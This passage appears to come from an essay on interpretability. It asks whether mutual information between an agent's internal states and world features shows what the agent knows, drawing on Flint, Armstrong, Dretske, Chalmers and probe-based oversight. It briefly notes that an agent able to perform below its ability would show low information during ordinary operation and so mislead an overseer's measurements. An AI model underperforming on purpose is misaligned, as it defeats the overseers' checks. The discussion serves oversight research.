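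But the light that reaches the camera also hits the computer's casing. Each photon may disturb the casing slightly, and over time these changes come to depend on where the object is. The casing could then carry as much information about the object's location as the computer's memory does, but it would be odd to conclude that the casing knows where the object is. Similarly, a rock in orbit accumulates traces of human affairs from light reflected off the Earth.

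Flint's third case is a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a diagram of its own processor. The computer seems to be learning about itself. However, the mutual information between the computer X and itself is

I(X;X) = H(X) − H(X|X) = H(X)

because X leaves no uncertainty about X. The score is at its maximum before the microscope is even switched on. By this standard, a rock is also a perfect map of itself.

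Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. The information must also be accessible and useful, so that whatever holds it can steer the future towards a goal. An overseer examining a chosen layer of a network won't be misled by the casing, but the network may contain something equivalent, such as the robot's wall-colour unit, which copies the colour of every wall and affects nothing.

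### Replies to the argument

The self-mapping computer is the weakest of the three cases. One commenter suggested looking at only part of the computer. If Z is the memory that holds the diagram and F is the processor's layout, which varies across repeated experiments, then I(F;Z) starts at zero and rises as the diagram fills in. The puzzle arises only when the feature is part of the state that the overseer measures. The new chess concepts in AlphaZero had the same problem, since each was a direction in the program's own activations and so counted as perfectly readable.

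The same commenter expected the casing's information to disappear under less precise measurement. A coarse measurement can still read a bit in computer memory, because the voltages for 0 and 1 are far apart, but it can't detect a displaced electron in the casing. Another commenter pointed out that many other influences disturb the casing. If they act like the random key of a one-time pad, which makes an encrypted message independent of the original, the casing carries no information about the object for anyone who doesn't know what those influences were.

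Noise alone may not be enough, though. Suppose the object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and each spot on the casing indicates the correct side 50.1% of the time. One spot carries about three millionths of a bit. But if a million spots err independently, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time, so together they carry at least 0.84 bits. Coarse measurement is the better reply because it stops anyone from reading the individual spots.

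Coarse measurement still doesn't distinguish knowledge from recorded data. Flint gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has recorded videos of people. The recordings are digital, so they survive coarse measurement, and may contain all the data needed to work out human psychology. He would worry much less about this vacuum cleaner than about one that had already worked it out.

A third commenter accepted the conclusion that Flint found absurd. In the commenter's view, the rock does hold knowledge of human affairs when it is described atom by atom, because a patient enough examiner could extract it, but not when it is described by its chemicals and visible cracks. On this view, knowledge depends on the level of description, much as usable information depends on the reader. Flint answered that he needed to know what a system can act on, and the commenter proposed that knowledge is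 actionable when its representation is simple enough.

Flint's counterexample was a piece of wood on which someone had carved the moon's position night after night. The carvings are a very simple record, but a textbook of Newtonian mechanics contains more actionable knowledge, even when it is stored as a complicated computer file. This seems to be because the textbook also applies to situations that nobody has recorded. Applying to unrecorded situations doesn't raise a mutual information score, which measures only how the state and the feature vary together in the chosen situations.

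A fourth commenter proposed keeping the simple definition and adding to it. Any mutual information would count as knowledge in a minimal sense, and it would be accessible if it made its holder better at reaching some goal. If an event slightly rearranges a sleeper's cells and has no other effect, the cells' information about the event is inaccessible. Flint objected that the definition now requires an account of goals. This is less of a problem for an overseer, who can use the agent's training task as the goal to test against, even if the agent has acquired others. The proposal then amounts to measuring information first and testing its use separately, which seems the most practical of the replies.

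An example from the same discussion also casts doubt on the claim that information is *necessary* for knowledge. One commenter didn't know the product of 384,384 and 20,201 until a calculator gave the answer, 7,764,941,184. The product is the same in every situation, so H(F) is zero, and the mutual information is zero both before and after the calculation. If the numbers vary, a state that contains both already determines their product, so the score is at its maximum before anyone multiplies them. In both versions the score doesn't change when the person learns the answer. Usable information would reflect this learning, provided the chosen family of readers couldn't do the multiplication.

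### The lazy meteorologist

Armstrong proposed mutual information as a test of what an internal variable stands for, and argued that a variable that passes the test in enough environments does show understanding. His example was a meteorologist whose job is to find a room's temperature. If someone puts the thermometer in the sun or in a fridge, or its display fails and flashes 99.99, its reading no longer follows the room's temperature. The meteorologist can move the thermometer, repair it or ignore it. Keeping an estimate accurate through so many kinds of interference requires some grasp of how heat and thermometers work.

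An agent can understand a concept even when its estimates carry little information about it. On a day off, the same meteorologist might give only a vague impression of the temperature. Suppose rooms are warm or cold equally often, and the meteorologist identifies them correctly 99% of the time at work but 60% of the time on days off. The estimates then carry 0.92 bits of information about whether a room is warm or cold at work and 0.03 bits on days off, although the meteorologist understands temperature equally well in both cases.

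Armstrong suggests two fixes. One is to ask how closely the estimate would follow the temperature if the meteorologist were trying. The other is to examine the meteorologist's whole model of temperature, which includes how sunlight affects a thermometer, even when no thermometer is in the sun. So he extended his definition from the accuracy of a single variable to the reliability of the model it belongs to.

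*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes occurrent attitudes from dispositional ones, and this distinction explains why the original score fails here. Occurrent attitudes are active at a given moment, such as a judgement someone is making now. Dispositional attitudes persist when inactive, as when a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. A neural network encodes occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional attitudes in its weights.

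An agent's weights contain whatever it has learned about doors, but because they are the same in every situation, they carry zero bits about whether a particular door is open. An overseer who measures activations will therefore detect this understanding only in situations where the agent uses it. If an agent can perform below its ability, low mutual information during ordinary operation is weak evidence of ignorance, so the overseer should also take the measurement when the agent has a strong reason to get the answer right.

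Some cases remain a matter of judgement. If a trusted colleague lies to the meteorologist about something to do with heat, the meteorologist may change a correct estimate to a wrong one. Armstrong points out that this could count either as a gap in the meteorologist's understanding of temperature or as an ordinary mistake about whom to trust.

### What "gavagai" refers to

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the linguist's observations so far also fit "food", "let's go hunting", "there will be a storm tonight" and "undetached rabbit part".

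Armstrong treats this as an empirical question about G, the variable in the speaker's brain that becomes active with the word. Enough observations will show whether G predicts rabbits or storms better. But rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always occur together in ordinary life, so G has exactly the same mutual information with both, however much data the linguist collects. Armstrong accepts this and counts G as a symbol for both.

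A very unusual situation might separate the two, but the speaker's reaction wouldn't show whether G had always had that meaning or the speaker had just extended it to a new case. Another approach is to check whether variables for "part" and "undetached" become active along with G, but identifying those variables raises the same problem.

Features that always vary together are mostly harmless to an overseer, because they lead to the same predictions. The dangerous ones diverge only after testing. Armstrong used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an example. A model trained on text may learn how people's use of the word "snow" relates to their use of "cold" without learning how snow relates to temperature. If all the test texts are accurate weather reports, the model's internal state could carry the same information about what people wrote as about the weather itself.

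Armstrong also warned against choosing either variable to make the correlation high. For any internal variable, someone could list every state a nearby waterfall was in while the variable was on, then define a feature as "the waterfall is in one of these states". The feature would match the variable perfectly on the recorded cases, but only because of how the list was made. A feature should therefore make sense without reference to the agent.

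The internal variable needs a similar restriction. A superintelligence with access to everything a person senses could calculate the temperature much more accurately than the person could, but that wouldn't show what the person believes the temperature is. Training a probe is similar, since it searches for whatever function of the agent's state best predicts the feature. The probe may therefore succeed because of what it computes from that state, even if the agent doesn't understand the feature.

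### Being wrong about the door

Suppose the rest of the robot's network has learned to drive forward when the door unit is on, and then a fault inverts the unit. The unit now indicates the wrong position 90% of the time, so the robot usually drives at shut doors and stops in front of open ones. The mutual information is still 0.53 bits, because inverting a unit doesn't change it, but the robot can't correct for a fault it hasn't detected.

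Counting this as an error requires a standard for what the unit is supposed to indicate. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to derive one from information theory. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he starts by observing that an average amount of information leaves out its content. One message may be that his grandmother has had a stroke and another that his daughter is getting married. It makes sense to average the amounts of information in the two messages, but not their meanings.

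He therefore defines the content of a single signal. A signal carries the information that the door is open if both of these conditions hold:

- Given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that the door is open is 1.
- Given only what the receiver already knows, the probability is less than 1.

By this definition, the working door unit never carries the information that the door is open, even though it provides 0.53 bits about the door on average. Dretske has three reasons for requiring certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that the door is open and the information that a lamp is on, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that both are true. Information could also be lost in a chain of copies even though each copy met the standard. Finally, someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and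 6 white ones doesn't *know*, without looking, that it is red.

If the probability has to be 1, information can never be false, so Dretske uses learning to explain false beliefs. During learning, an internal structure acquires the role of carrying a certain kind of information, and this role determines its content. A belief is false when the structure becomes active but fails to perform that role. The inverted door unit would then misrepresent the door, because it acquired its role when "on" coincided with open doors.

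An overseer can apply a similar standard by keeping a probe trained before the fault. Suppose this probe assigns 90% probability to whatever the unit indicates. After the fault, its cross-entropy rises from 0.47 to 3.0 bits, and the estimate of mutual information falls from 0.53 to −2.0 bits. A new probe would learn the inversion and return the estimate to 0.53 bits. The old probe reveals the fault because it still uses the code that the rest of the network learned.

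How a system learned doesn't always provide the standard of correctness that people want. The insect classifier described by Taylor and colleagues learned to identify bugs from bubbles in the microscope slides. Dretske holds that carrying information requires a lawful connection, so a thermometer carries information about its own room but not about another room that happens to be equally warm. The classifier's output depended on the bubbles and only happened to match the bugs. On this account, the output seems to be about bubbles, and it would not misrepresent anything if it correctly indicated the bubbles but named the wrong bug. The classifier's designers would disagree, but their standard comes from the purpose they had in mind rather than from how the classifier learned.

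Even when we know which event a system represents, we may not know whether the system believes the event has happened or wants it to happen. Chalmers points out that this difference matters a great deal for safety. Suppose a robot has a goal unit that is on when it wants a door open and off when it wants the door shut, and the robot always moves the door to the position it wants within a minute. If the unit is on half the time, it carries one bit of information about the door's position a minute later. A unit that predicted the position just as reliably, without influencing it, would get the same score.

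Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's goals, judgements and degrees of confidence. His sample log for a chess program includes the goal of winning and the judgement that a certain queen move will win, with a probability of 0.8. He notes that probes apply most naturally to belief-like states, because training them requires labels and independent information about a system's goals is hard to get. The Sokoban agent was a partial exception, since its later moves provided labels for its plans.

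### Adding a person to the formula

A person may have supplied the labels for F, but the formula for I(F;Z) has no term for whether anyone understands them. Replacing the English labels with Latin words or arbitrary numbers doesn't change the score. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of "intraepithelial", which may be essential in explaining a diagnosis to a doctor but means nothing to most patients. A medical network's score for this concept is the same whether the explanation is for a doctor or a patient.

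Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, add the user's background to the formula. Let ŷ be a model's prediction, e an explanation, and u a summary of what the user already understands about the case. They measure the explanation's value as

I(e; ŷ | u)

This is the number of bits the explanation provides about the prediction beyond what the user already has. The best explanation is the one with the highest value among those the designer allows.

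Take the earlier robot that enters a room only if the door is open, which it is half the time, and the doorway is clear, which it is on half of those occasions. Suppose the designer allows two possible explanations:

| Explanation | Value to someone who can't see the door | Value to someone who can see whether it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the door is open | 0.31 bits | 0 bits |
| Whether someone is in the doorway | 0.12 bits | 0.50 bits |

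Which explanation is better depends on what the user already knows, as it should. But the user in this formula is only a summary of the input and never has to follow the explanation. If the designer allowed it, an encrypted copy of the prediction would get the maximum value, because the formula places no limit on what the user can decode. Jung and Nardelli recognise that the designer has to ensure comprehensibility through the choice of allowed explanations, but the formula doesn't help with that choice. Their example, which has no human participants, predicts the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki and uses the average brightness of the nearby pixels as the "user".

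*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) applies a similar idea to training the model itself. It measures explainability by the conditional entropy H(ŷ|u), the user's remaining uncertainty about the prediction ŷ given a signal u, and trains the model to keep this low. For a hate speech detector, the signal could be the presence of certain keywords. A user who sees the door has 0.5 bits of uncertainty about whether the careful robot will enter. A robot that entered whenever the door was open would reduce this to zero, but it would also drive into people. A predictable agent may therefore be easier to understand because it takes less into account.

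### Matching the machine's variables to a person's concepts

Marconato and colleagues treat the person as a second observer. The machine and the person receive the same input, and each converts it into variables. The person's variables are concepts they can name. To find out which names apply to the machine's variables, the person plays a game with an imaginary knob for each concept, such as an object's colour or size. They turn one knob at a time and watch how the machine's variables change.

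The machine is *aligned* with the person if its variables satisfy two conditions:

- Each machine variable depends on only one human concept. If that concept stays fixed, changing the others has no effect on the variable.
- As the concept increases, the variable's average value either always rises or always falls.

Suppose a door has four equally common positions, from shut to fully open. One unit takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 for these positions, in order, and another takes 3, 1, 4, 2. Both units carry two bits about the position, so mutual information doesn't distinguish them, but only the first unit satisfies the second condition. A person opening the door could easily work out what the first unit records, but would have to memorise the second unit's code.

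The reverse can also happen. If a unit is on 51% of the time when a door is open and 49% of the time when it is shut, and nothing else affects it, the unit meets both conditions but carries only about 0.0003 bits of information about the door. An overseer therefore needs both alignment, which shows that a variable has a simple relationship to a concept, and mutual information, which measures how reliable that relationship is. Neither detects misrepresentation. An inverted door unit still meets both conditions, because the second allows a variable to fall as the concept rises.

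Alignment can also reduce the number of labelled examples needed to name the variables. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching a set of yes/no variables to a person's ℓ concepts could take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples if the set is unaligned, but a number roughly proportional to ℓ if it is aligned. With 20 concepts, 2^ℓ is over a million. The labels should come from the person who will use the explanations, because other people may attach different meanings to the same words. Collecting enough labels from a busy specialist is difficult.

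The two conditions are too strict for some concepts. For example, a machine might record an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks in terms of left–right and up–down. Marconato and colleagues therefore let groups of variables mix, as long as the person can follow the conversion. They leave it to user studies to determine which conversions people can follow. They also accept that alignment doesn't guarantee understanding, since a person may be inattentive, confused or overloaded with information. Understanding doesn't require perfect alignment either, because people often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean.

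### Testing whether people can predict the agent

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability by comparing the model's conclusions with a person's. Let m be the model, h the person's way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into human terms. The model is interpretable to that person if, for every input x,

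τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Running the model and translating its answer should give the same result as translating the input and letting the person work out the answer. If this holds for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable.

Checking every input is usually impossible. There are about 10³⁰ possible pictures made of 100 black or white pixels. If the answer depends on the picture only through ten yes/no concepts, there are 1,024 cases to check. This requires I(Y;X|C) = 0, where Y is the answer, X the input and C the concepts, which means the input provides no more information about the answer once the concepts are known. Leakage breaks this condition when it lets information outside the concepts affect the answer.

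A person can pass this test and still be wrong about what the model's variables mean. Suppose a robot enters a room unless either of two units is on. One unit is on when the door is shut, and the other when the floor is wet. An overseer who has the two labels swapped will still predict every action correctly, because either unit keeps the robot out. But when the robot stops at a shut door, the overseer will think the floor is wet and send someone to mop it.

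Barbiero and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model's concepts for the digits zero and one have swapped names, but its judgements about even numbers are still right. They suggest using a probe to match each variable with the right concept. Mutual information reveals the mistake if doors and floors vary independently, because the first unit then carries information about the door and none about the floor.

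They say their definition covers an informal one from 2016 by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, in which a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently" predict its results. The equation covers "correctly" but not "efficiently", since it holds even if the person needs a week for each prediction. Only tests with people can measure the time and effort a prediction takes.

The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles took a test of roughly this kind, since solving a puzzle meant finding the move AlphaZero chose. However, they learned from AlphaZero's moves, not from readings of its internal state. An experimenter would have to compare people's predictions with and without such readings to find out whether the readings help.

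The Barber–Agakov bound suggests a way to score this comparison in bits, with the person taking the place of the probe. Let A be the agent's action, R the reading the person sees, and q(a|r) the probability the person gives to each action. Then

I(A;R) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(A|R)]

The right-hand side measures how much of the reading's information about the action the person manages to use.

The robot enters only when the door is open and the doorway is clear, which happens 25% of the time. Without a reading, a person can do no better than give entering a probability of 25% every time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. With an accurate reading of the door, the person can rule out entering when the door is shut and give it 50% when the door is open. This leaves 0.5 bits, a gain of 0.31 bits. Counting correct guesses would miss the improvement, because the best possible accuracy is 75% in both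 cases. If people gave these ideal probabilities, 100 predictions would measure the gain to within a standard error of about 0.06 bits. The experimenter would have to limit how extreme the answers can be, since a single wrong answer given with complete certainty has an infinite penalty.

The participants should see the same scene in both conditions. Otherwise they might do better with the reading only because it describes the door, which they could have seen for themselves. A reading of the robot's state is most useful when the robot is wrong, for example when the door is open but the door unit indicates that it is shut. Someone who sees only the scene would expect the robot to enter, while someone who also sees the unit could predict that it will stay. The experiment therefore needs enough of these cases, even if they are rare in normal use.

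The experimenter should also ask overseers what would have to change for the robot to act differently. The overseer who confused the shut door with the wet floor would predict every action correctly but get this question wrong.
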